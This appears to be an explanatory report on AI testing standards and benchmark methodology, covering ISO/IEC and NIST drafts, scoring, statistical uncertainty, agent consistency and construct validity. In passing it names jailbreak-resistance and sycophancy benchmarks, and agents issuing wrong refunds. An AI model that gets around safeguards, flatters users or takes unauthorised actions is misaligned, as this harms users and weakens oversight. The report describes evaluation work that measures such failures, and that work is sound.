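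With *b* = 30 and *c* = 15, the statistic is 5.0. Two equally good programs would differ by at least this much about 2.5% of the time. With *b* = 130 and *c* = 115, A still leads by 15 images, but the statistic is only 0.9, and two equally good programs would differ by at least this much about a third of the time. A buyer who sees only the two accuracy scores cannot tell these cases apart.

The 24029 series concerns robustness, which is roughly a system's ability to keep performing well when its inputs change. Part 1 classifies methods for assessing robustness as statistical, formal or empirical. Part 2 covers formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system has a given property for every input in a stated range, including untested inputs.

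A controller far simpler than a neural network can illustrate the idea. It stops a pump whenever its score, 2*x* − *y*, is above 0.5, where *x* and *y* are sensor readings. With *x* = 0.6 and *y* = 0.3, the score is 0.9 and the pump stops. If each reading could be wrong by up to 0.1, the lowest possible score is 2(0.5) − 0.4 = 0.6, so no error of that size can change the decision. If each could be wrong by 0.2, the score could fall to 2(0.4) − 0.5 = 0.3, and the pump would keep running.

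In a neural network, the calculation passes through many layers, and finding exact limits on the output quickly requires too much computation. According to NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), formal verification of large models is generally not achievable. The method is therefore more useful for a small network in an industrial controller than for a chatbot. The tester also has to choose the range of errors, and in the pump example, whether the controller passes depends on choosing 0.1 or 0.2.

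ISO/IEC 25059 adapts an existing software quality model to AI. A quality model is an organised list of properties that buyers and suppliers can use to write requirements. The properties added for AI include robustness, transparency and how far a user can control the system. A hospital could use the list to notice that its contract has no transparency requirement, but it would need other documents to measure transparency, such as TS 25058, which gives guidance on evaluating AI systems against the model.

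The model also includes "societal and ethical risk mitigation", and critics object that technical experts are settling questions of value. The experts can reply that naming a property does not settle how much of it is enough, and that they leave that decision to legislators, buyers or managers. The lack of pass marks supports this reply. But even choosing a metric can involve a value judgement. In the letters example, averaging the two success rates gives a complaint nine times as much weight as an invoice, and somebody has to decide whether that weighting is right.

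The voting rules add to the problem because a country's vote against a draft counts only if the country submits technical comments. A country that thinks nobody should use emotion-recognition software in schools cannot give that as its only reason for voting against a draft on testing such software. The rule probably exists to stop countries from blocking a draft over its wording, but it also makes it hard to object that a standard should not exist. A committee can reduce the problem by describing several metrics and explaining what each one favours, as long as it doesn't present one of them as the neutral choice.

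The 42119 series extends established software testing practice to AI. Part 2, a joint project of SC 42 and SC 7, the committee on software engineering, explains how to apply the existing ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software standards to AI systems. Engineers ordinarily test software by comparing its output with a known correct answer, but for an AI system that answer may not exist or may be expensive to obtain.

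One technique in the software standards, metamorphic testing, partly avoids this difficulty. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks whether the output matches the prediction. For the welfare chatbot, a tester could list the same family members in a different order, which should not change the answer. If the chatbot first says the family qualifies and then says it doesn't, one answer is wrong, and the tester has found an error without having to ask a caseworker which one. The technique cannot detect an error if the chatbot gives the same wrong answer both times.

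Other parts of the series are in preparation. BSI, the British standards body, lists a draft of Part 3, on verification and validation, and NIST is contributing to two parts on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Different committees can also try to cover the same subject. In April 2024 SC 7 wanted to start a separate standard on testing machine-learning systems, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) objected that it overlapped significantly with a specification already under development.

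### NIST's zero drafts

NIST announced its zero drafts pilot in March 2025, after people involved in AI standards had repeatedly told the agency that the work was too slow and needed a wider range of expertise. NIST concedes that it is hard to solve both problems at once, since having more participants usually means more disagreements to settle.

Under the pilot, NIST chooses a topic, publishes an outline, takes comments, writes a full draft and revises it after more comments. It then submits the text to a standards organisation as a proposal for a new project. Anyone can comment by email without joining a committee or paying a fee. In *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz also lists listening sessions hosted by outside organisations and NIST's AI consortium among the sources of input.

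NIST proposed four topics and took up two: the documentation of datasets and models, and testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). It set aside a map of terms for the parts of an AI system, and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, such as watermarks. Among other factors, NIST considered overlap with existing projects when choosing.

The documentation draft is further along. NIST released it in July 2026 and took comments on it until 16 September to inform the next version, which may be the last. It contains templates for describing datasets and models to the public consistently. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) notes that the templates could help organisations that lack the resources to design their own.

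The TEVV standard was still an outline at the end of July 2026, more than ten months after comments on it were due in September 2025. The TEVV-Athlon draft that NIST published in August 2026 is a separate document. NIST plans to make the TEVV standard a general framework to help organisations choose their own tests. The main clauses would define terms, explain what each kind of evaluation requires, and show how to turn objectives into requirements and then into a plan. Specific methods would appear mostly in an appendix.

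Much of the outline defines terms. Evaluation is the broadest. It means determining how far something meets stated criteria. Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. Testing is one method of evaluation that follows a specified, repeatable procedure.

The welfare chatbot shows why the distinction between verification and validation matters. Suppose the city's contract limits wrong refusals to 2%, and the supplier runs the 1,000 imaginary households through the chatbot to show that it complies. This is verification by testing. The city might then interview residents and discover that many give up because the questions confuse them. The chatbot would have passed verification but failed validation, and readers of a report that described it only as "tested" would not know this.

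NIST gives several reasons for not prescribing methods. Developers often don't know how customers will use a model, as the AI RMF notes, and customers lack the developers' technical knowledge. Engineers often cannot break an AI system into parts and test each one separately, as they would with ordinary software, and many findings will be probabilities. NIST also thinks the field is moving too fast for a specific, technical standard.

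This caution appears to conflict with NIST's own priorities, which list TEVV methods and metrics among the topics that are urgently needed and ready for standardisation. NIST considers test datasets to need more scientific work first, and explainability much more. The two positions are consistent if "ready" refers to established metrics, such as those in TS 4213, and the new framework covers everything less settled. But a company that wants to test an AI agent would learn more from the framework about how to plan the testing than about which tests to run.

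Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts AI models, objected in its comments that evaluation includes more than testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), such as benchmarking, exploratory testing and studies of real-world effects. NIST's outline allows for some of this, since it treats evaluation as a broad category and mentions benchmarks and interviews. The objection is still useful because a committee could easily focus mostly on the methods that are easiest to specify.

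It is too early to tell whether the pilot saves time. NIST published the first full draft about 16 months after announcing the pilot, and by the end of July 2026 it had not submitted either document to a standards body. The TEVV draft has to go to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes it and SC 42 accepts, the normal procedure begins, with its 36-month limit. A thorough first draft could shorten that procedure considerably, but SC 42 could reopen questions that NIST thought it had settled.

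NIST would then have no more influence than a typical contributor to a national body, and it does not expect to maintain the text. Public comments would help shape the proposal, but the people who attend SC 42's meetings would decide how much of that input to keep. ISO and IEC would own the copyright in the published standard, so readers might have to pay for it even though the original draft was free.

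## How a benchmark is built, run and reported

NIST released a draft guide to benchmark testing, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2), on 30 January 2026, while its proposed TEVV standard was still an outline. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, whether they work for a developer, a customer or an outside tester. It divides their work into three stages: choosing benchmarks that suit an objective, running them, and analysing and reporting the results.

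Comments on the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 closed on 31 March. A *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) from civil rights groups and a *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) from researchers at Princeton University are both dated that day. No final version appears to have come out by early December. The final version may have a different number, since NIST numbered its November draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), SP 2400-801. The International Network's guide for evaluators, which builds on AI 800-2, still refers readers to its draft.

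To choose a benchmark well, evaluators need to know how its makers found the questions, determined the answers and decided what counts as correct. The Network's guide does not cover how to build a benchmark.

### Stating the purpose

The Network wants evaluators to define what they are measuring before they choose or run a test, and to measure each part separately if there are several. For example, a test of "customer service" might combine knowledge of the refund rules and politeness in one score. If a chatbot scored 70%, a reader couldn't tell whether it lost points for getting the rules wrong, being rude, or both.

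A benchmark's purpose also affects what counts as a good score. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, through a partnership with CAISSI. The benchmark is meant to help government agencies determine how risky AI models are in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). An agency worried about chemical weapons might be alarmed by the same high score that a school would want from a tutoring program.

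For some purposes, such as assessing misuse, evaluators might care more about a model's best performance than its average, because a determined attacker can try many times. The Princeton comment notes that AI 800-2 lists measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether leading models reliably solve problems that most people find easy. The researchers, who work at Google, left out tasks that require tools or long sequences of actions so that the results would reflect the model alone.

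### Collecting the questions

Kelly and colleagues started with widely shared social media posts about models failing at simple tasks. They added public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams to make a trial set of 500 questions. They sorted these questions into 23 narrow abilities, such as counting objects in a picture, and then wrote new questions for each.

The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was easy to explain, that people could solve it without expertise, and that it would look absurd for a leading model to fail. This left 321 questions. The researchers then tried to write four variants of each one, for example by changing the names or rearranging the picture, and at least one of seven models had to get each variant wrong. They succeeded for 315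 questions, each of which forms a "family" of five with its variants.

Choosing questions that models fail helps a new benchmark avoid saturation. But a model that scores 97% on this benchmark would probably score higher on easy questions in general, because the researchers discarded the ones that the models had no trouble with. Six of the seven models used in this selection came from Google and Anthropic and only one from OpenAI, so the benchmark may contain more of the questions that Google's and Anthropic's models find hard. OpenAI's models took the top two places, but it is difficult to tell how much the selection helped them.

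### Fixing the correct answers

The researchers gave each original question to four people who had not written or reviewed it. These people worked with pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, without calculators or web searches, and got 80.3% of the answers right. The researchers removed 64 families because fewer than three of the four people had solved the original question.

They then audited the remaining 251 families and removed 115 more because of problems such as ambiguous wording, inaccurate reference answers, variants that changed the task, and faulty automatic scoring. After dropping one variant from each surviving family, they had 136 families of four, or 544 questions. Nearly half the families that had passed the human check failed the audit, which suggests that benchmarks without such an audit may contain many flawed questions.

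*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service conversations. Some of these tasks had a wrong answer in the key, and others were ambiguous. An agent that handles such a task correctly can lose a point, and it will then look overconfident if it said it was confident.

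Errors in the answer key also limit how high a system can score by answering correctly. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a system that is always right will score 95%. A score of 99% would then be suspicious, because the key may have been in the system's training data.

### Turning answers into a score

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but free text is harder because a program that looks for "4" will reject "four" or "There are four mugs". Programmers can write rules for common variations, but no list of rules will cover every way to explain why a family qualifies for a benefit. Human graders can score such answers well but are slow and expensive, so many evaluators use another language model instead.

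Kelly and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. It received the question, the model's final answer and a reference answer or list of criteria, and returned "yes" or "no". The researchers then had a rival company's model, Claude Fable 5.2, review a sample of the answers marked wrong. It flagged about 3% of them as possibly correct or defensible. This suggests that few of the answers marked wrong were in fact correct, but the review did not look for wrong answers that the judge had marked correct.

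Judges can compare an answer with a reference fairly easily, but rating the quality of an essay is harder, and judges can reasonably disagree. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) analyses four benchmarks that rely on model judges. On two of them, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, differences between the systems under test accounted for only 4.1–4.5% of the variation in scores. With 30 questions, one judge and one run, the smallest detectable difference ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points on a 0–5 scale.

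Adding questions improves reliability only up to a point. If a judge likes long answers, a system that writes at length will have an unfair advantage however many questions there are. Only adding judges with different tastes can average out that advantage. On three of the four benchmarks, a single judge could not reach the conventional level of reliability with any number of questions. On AlpacaEval 2, a single judge needed 153 questions to match the reliability of two judges with 30. These results depend on which judges are in the pool, so a reliability figure means little unless the researchers name the judges.

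The Network recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to test whatever a machine can score easily. For instance, a department might test whether a chatbot quotes the right income limit rather than whether an applicant understood the answer, which is harder to score.

Evaluators also have to decide how to score missing answers. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures because their questions were harmless. On their strictest measure, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0%, but it would have scored 67.4% if they had counted its refusals as correct. For a test about weapons, evaluators might want to count refusals as successes.

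### Running the test

The protocol is the set of procedures for running a benchmark, including the wording of the prompts, the tools a model can use and the limits on its output. AI 800-2's principles for designing a protocol include comparability between systems, resemblance to real use, and cost control. These can conflict. Giving every model the same prompt may favour one model over another, even though it seems fair. The Network advises scoring all outputs in the same way but letting the purpose of the evaluation determine how far to standardise the prompts and settings. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should adapt the prompt to that model, and record each change and its effect.

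**Prompts.** Gemini Ultra's two MMLU scores came from different procedures. Even prompt changes that should make no difference can affect the result. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task in five ways without changing its meaning, such as replacing "cancel my subscription" with "end my plan". Some models' results held up much better than others'.

**Tools.** In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o4-mini model scored 92.7% on that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition, without tools. When the model could write and run Python code, it scored 99.5%. The first score is better evidence of how well the model reasons on its own, and the second of what a customer with the same tools can expect.

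**Token budgets.** Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most recent models can write out long reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can usually set the level of effort. Kelly and colleagues measured how this setting affects a consistency score that requires 16 correct answers across four versions of a question. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.1% at low effort and 80.5% at high effort. The difference was 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but three points on visual tasks.

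The effort setting can reverse a ranking. At the highest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra led Gemini 4 Neon by 92.4% to 85.8%. At low effort, Neon's score hardly changed, while Astra's fell by at least 18 points, leaving it well behind. The published ranking would therefore mislead a buyer who plans to save money by using low effort. An output limit can also cut a model off before it answers, which happened to Claude Haiku 5.5 on 2% of its tries.

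**Sampling settings.** A language model gives every possible next token a score, then picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The probability of picking token *i* is proportional to exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*), where *s*ᵢ is the token's score and *T* is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. The model picks the first token 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, that share approaches 100%.

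Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical answers. Rabanser and colleagues used that setting wherever the provider allowed it, and the results still varied between runs. They attribute the variation to causes such as tiny rounding differences, which can depend on how many other requests a server is handling. Kelly and colleagues instead kept each provider's default settings, which are probably closer to what most customers use.

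AI 800-2 also includes a practice on debugging the evaluation, because broken test software can cause a low score. Evaluators can find such problems by reading some of the failed answers. Of the 5,823 failures that Kelly and colleagues classified by cause, 95% were wrong answers, 3% were refusals and 2% were answers that ran out of space. Only five came from the test software or its connection to the model.

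### How certain a score is

A score of 80% can be used to estimate how well the system does on exactly the questions in the benchmark, or how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published in February as AI 800-3. The two estimates are often about the same, but their uncertainty differs.

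Suppose a model answers each of 200 questions once and gets 160 right. The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The standard error, roughly the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(0.16/200), or about 2.8 percentage points.

That variance has two sources. Some questions are harder than others, and a model may give different answers to the same question. If the model always gets 136 of the questions right, always gets 16 wrong, and has a 50% chance on each of the other 48, its expected score is still 80%. The variance between questions is then 0.10 and the variance within them is 0.06.

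If the evaluator runs the test five times and averages the results, the within-question part shrinks to 0.06/5 = 0.012. The between-question part stays at 0.10, because the evaluator is still using the same 200 questions.

| What the evaluator wants to know | Standard error, one run | Standard error, five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized accuracy | √((0.10 + 0.06)/200) = 2.8 points | √((0.10 + 0.012)/200) = 2.4 points |
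| Benchmark accuracy | √(0.06/200) = 1.7 points | √(0.012/200) = 0.8 points |

Benchmark accuracy concerns only the questions in the benchmark, so their difficulty adds no uncertainty, and repeating the test reduces the remaining uncertainty a lot. For generalized accuracy, even unlimited runs of the same questions would leave a standard error of 2.2 points. An evaluator limited to 1,000 answers would do better to ask 1,000 different questions once, which gives a standard error of 1.3 points, than to ask 200 questions five times.

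The distinction can affect whether we conclude that one model is better than another. Suppose a second model scores 83% over five runs, with the same variances. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 1.1 points for benchmark accuracy and 3.3 points for generalized accuracy. The second model is very likely better on these 200 questions, but the evidence that it would be better on similar ones is weak. Comparing the models question by question would usually give a more precise answer, because a hard set of questions tends to lower both scores. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

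Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond (very difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). They compared ordinary averages with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a method common in other fields but not among AI evaluators.

In a simple GLMM, each system has an ability, *a*, and each question has a difficulty, *d*. The probability *p* of a correct answer depends on the difference between them: log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*. A system with an ability of 1.4 has about an 80% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly, and a 35% chance if the difficulty is 2. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the right and wrong answers, typically assuming that the difficulties follow a bell curve. The model is "mixed" because it treats the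 systems as the particular ones the evaluator cares about, and the questions as a sample from a larger supply.

The GLMMs and ordinary averages gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the GLMMs had narrower confidence intervals. GLMMs require more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data. They also cannot make a benchmark representative. If a benchmark's makers kept only questions that models had failed, generalized accuracy covers "similar questions" chosen in the same way, not those that customers usually ask.

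The method also reveals differences between tasks that an average hides. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, they tended to answer each question consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On the arguments, they more often gave different answers to the same question, so a majority vote over several tries might help more there.

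The estimated difficulties of the GPQA-Diamond questions were only weakly related to their writers' difficulty labels. Kelly and colleagues found an even larger mismatch between people and models. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models struggled to count objects and read text in images, which people found easy. Evaluators therefore cannot rely on their own sense of difficulty to predict where a model will fail.

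### Measuring consistency

Two systems can have the same average score and fail in very different ways. If a booking agent fails on every trip with a child and on no others, the airline can send those customers to a person. But if it fails at random on one trip in five, the airline does not know which bookings to check.

Rabanser and colleagues developed twelve metrics to measure such differences and grouped them under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The Princeton researchers' comment to NIST uses results for 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The later conference paper covers 15 models, which were released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

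The researchers tested the agents on tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. They ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made tools fail 20% of the time. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was and used a language model to look for violations such as a wrong refund.

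Their metric for consistent outcomes is the average across tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task. An agent that succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five gets 1 for that task. If it succeeds in four, it gets (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. An agent that completes the same 80% of tasks in every run would therefore score 1, while one that completes every task in four runs out of five would score 0.36, although both succeed 80% of the time.

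Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months of releases, but the researchers' overall reliability score rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The agents generally handled broken tools well, but many still had trouble with reworded instructions. Recent models' confidence estimates were more accurate, but on GAIA the estimates were not noticeably better at distinguishing successes from failures. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

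Making a model more accurate does not necessarily make it more consistent. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but no agent in the study was close to 100% accuracy on every task. It is fair to object that the overall score depends on debatable choices. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability with equal weight, but a company that wants an agent to write advertisements may not care whether it takes the same steps each time. The researchers left safety out of the average so that good results elsewhere could not hide a rare disaster. They also acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks and one set of supporting software for each.

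Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, most of them newer, on simple questions instead of long tasks. They asked each model every question six times. For their strictest score, they calculated the chance that four tries drawn from the six would all be right, then multiplied the results for the four versions of a question in each family. The chance is 1 if all six tries are right, but one in three if five are right, because only five of the 15 possible sets of four avoid the error. A model that makes one mistake in 24 tries on a family therefore has an accuracy of 96% but a consistency score of 33%.

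The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. The gap between the two scores was larger for weaker models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when it had to be right every time.

Some of this drop is expected mathematically, because a model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their errors were concentrated on particular questions.

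GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were almost entirely repeatable. On average, it had a 97.9% chance of solving a question at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of solving it all four times. When it failed a family of questions, it was mostly because it kept failing one version while solving the others. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, the figures were 83.6% and 52.6%, so its users would often get a different result by asking again. The researchers call both problems a lack of reliability, but repeatable errors are easier to find and fix.

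The study is also only weak evidence that people are more reliable than the best models. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions in the final set right, even though the researchers had removed the ones that people found hardest. The top five models scored higher than that on a single try, and the researchers didn't ask anyone to answer a whole family of questions four times. The results show that leading models still make mistakes on simple tasks, especially visual ones, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

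The Princeton comment urges NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. Evaluators need more than one run to measure consistency. The draft presents the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, which makes sense for evaluators who only want a precise average, since new questions are usually a better use of the money.

### Reporting the result

AI 800-2 encourages evaluators to share the details of a test and to qualify their claims. For the example above, a better report than "Model X scores 80%" would say that the model averaged 80% over five runs on 200 questions, without tools and at the default settings. It would also give a margin of error of about 1.5 points for these questions and 4.6 points for similar questions, and identify the versions of the model and the benchmark.

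The draft also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each question, and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Transcripts record the steps an agent took as well as whether it succeeded. The Princeton researchers used theirs to find that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench, which they could not have learned from the final accuracy scores.

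If researchers publish a whole benchmark, developers may train on its questions, deliberately or not. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private. Outsiders can judge the style of the questions from this sample, but they have to trust the researchers about the answers to the other 432.

### Tests on data that models have not seen

NIST's newest testing programme relies on private data throughout. In a road map dated 24 July, NIST (2026) describes the AI Technology Evaluation, in which the agency acts as a neutral host. Organisations with unpublished data can submit a dataset and a task, and developers can submit models. NIST runs the models in a closed environment, so that developers cannot train on the test data, and scores them all with the same metrics.

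A hospital, for example, could find out how well several models read its scans without releasing the scans or building its own testing laboratory. A developer would learn how its model compares with others on data the developer could not have prepared for. NIST plans to publish a leaderboard that lists the model, dataset, task, metric, score and uncertainty for each result.

The programme started with three tests and results from a single model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first tasks all involve image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and the evaluation period was due to begin in August 2026. NIST will add only a few tests and models at first, but hopes to eventually cover hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields. Participation is voluntary, so developers who expect a poor result can choose not to take part.

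Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the answer key, like those in τ-bench, so NIST and the organisation that supplied the data would have to find them. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting performance on the current tasks to carry over to new data and tasks. The agency thinks some generalisation might be possible once there are many more tasks. With only three, even very precise scores would be weak evidence of how a model would do on a fourth.

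## Whether a benchmark measures what its name says

A score can be precise and repeatable and still describe the wrong thing. Social scientists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they study many things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and social class. They call such a property a construct and infer it from what they can observe. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that people who build computer systems tend to confuse constructs with the stand-ins they measure.

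One of their examples comes from American health care, where software helps pick patients for programmes that offer extra support with complex health problems. The programmes are for the patients with the greatest needs, but needs are hard to measure, so many developers had their software predict each patient's costs instead. Black patients often had less access to care, so they cost less than white patients with similar needs. In one such system that researchers analysed, only 18% of the patients picked were Black. More accurate cost predictions would not have solved this, because the mistake was to treat costs as needs.

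Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct and not something else. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of it. For a test of mathematical reasoning, they lead to questions like these:

| Aspect | Question |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? |
| Content validity | Do the problems cover all of mathematical reasoning, and only that? |
| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with those from other good tests of mathematical reasoning? |
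| Discriminant validity | Do the scores avoid tracking other abilities, such as reading speed? |
| Predictive validity | Do the scores predict related things outside the test, such as success in a physics course? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores support plausible theories about mathematical reasoning? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on the scores? |

Validity is a matter of degree, and it depends on what somebody wants to conclude from the score. In 2021 OpenAI released GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems. Suppose a company announces that its model scored 90% on GSM8K and can therefore reason. The conclusion relies on four premises:

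1. "Reasoning" has a clear definition.
2. The problems are a fair sample of those that require reasoning.
3. The score depends on reasoning and on little else.
4. The model would do about as well outside the test.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school maths. They would want a clearer argument before anyone extended the result to logical reasoning in general.

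### Definitions and samples

Unclear definitions were already a problem in tests of bias before ChatGPT came out. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined four widely used datasets for detecting stereotypes in language software. Such datasets typically pair two similar sentences, and the software scores badly if it tends to favour the stereotyped one. Blodgett's team found that the datasets' makers often had not explained what they were trying to measure, and that many pairs were flawed. In the invented pair "My Finnish neighbour is quiet" and "My Italian neighbour is tall", for example, both the nationality and the trait differ, so a preference for one sentence could have several causes.

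*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), an early audit of benchmarks more generally, checked 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices. It found large differences in quality, with significant problems even in commonly used benchmarks. Most makers did not report whether differences between models were statistically significant, or make their results easy to replicate. The researchers also published a checklist for benchmark makers and a website with their assessments, to which they planned to add more.

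Bean and colleagues followed with a much larger review focused on construct validity. Twenty-nine experts read papers on 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined the property the benchmark was supposed to measure, but the experts considered nearly half of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. "Harmlessness" is one of the contested terms. If a chatbot refuses to explain how a lock works, one benchmark maker might count the refusal as harmless and another as a failure to help a locksmith.

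Sampling was weaker still, with only 17% of the benchmarks using random sampling for any of their questions and 12% relying entirely on data that was easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME mathematics competition, where the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple because contestants have no calculators. A model's score on these problems would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

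These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference.

Safety benchmarks are especially hard to make representative because nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 170 tested only known risks, typically with fixed prompts, while two tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Only 72 included a statement of the risks they did not cover. The focus on known risks is understandable, since a scoring rule has to specify in advance what counts as a failure. But a good score is then evidence about the listed risks, and a company that calls its model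 "safe" is usually claiming more.

Safety benchmarks for AI agents cover many kinds of risk but share some limitations. Of the 40 in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), 34 run in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps an agent's actions from affecting the outside world. Twenty-four measure only safety, so an agent that did nothing might score well on some of them.

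### What else affects the score

Some metrics reward a system that isn't doing the task. In R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 records of agents at work, a model must judge whether each record shows unsafe behaviour. The usual metric is F1, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.69. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that five of 21 models scored lower than this, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. Averaging the success rates on safe and unsafe records would fix the problem, because always answering "unsafe" would then score 0.5, the same as guessing.

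More often, a score depends partly on an ability the benchmark's makers did not intend to test. A model has to read the question and do arithmetic, as well as reason, to solve a GSM8K problem. GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would prefer to remove the arithmetic from the benchmark itself by accepting an expression such as "12 × 7 − 5" as the answer. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed required a specific output format, so a model could lose points for a misplaced bracket.

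### Safety scores that follow capability

The same problem affects safety benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether they measure anything different from general capability. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting ordinary capability improvements as progress on safety.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, and put the scores on a common scale. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models. This sum accounted for 71% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks, so they used it as each model's capability score.

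Next, they compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. When no models tie, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. It ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

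In the table below, a positive correlation means that more capable models got better safety scores.

| Benchmark | What it is supposed to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Methods for supervising AI that surpasses people | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Understanding of everyday ethical norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
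| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. The share depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. QuALITY, for instance, is a reading test that researchers had used in experiments on supervising AI, and more capable models can be expected to read better.

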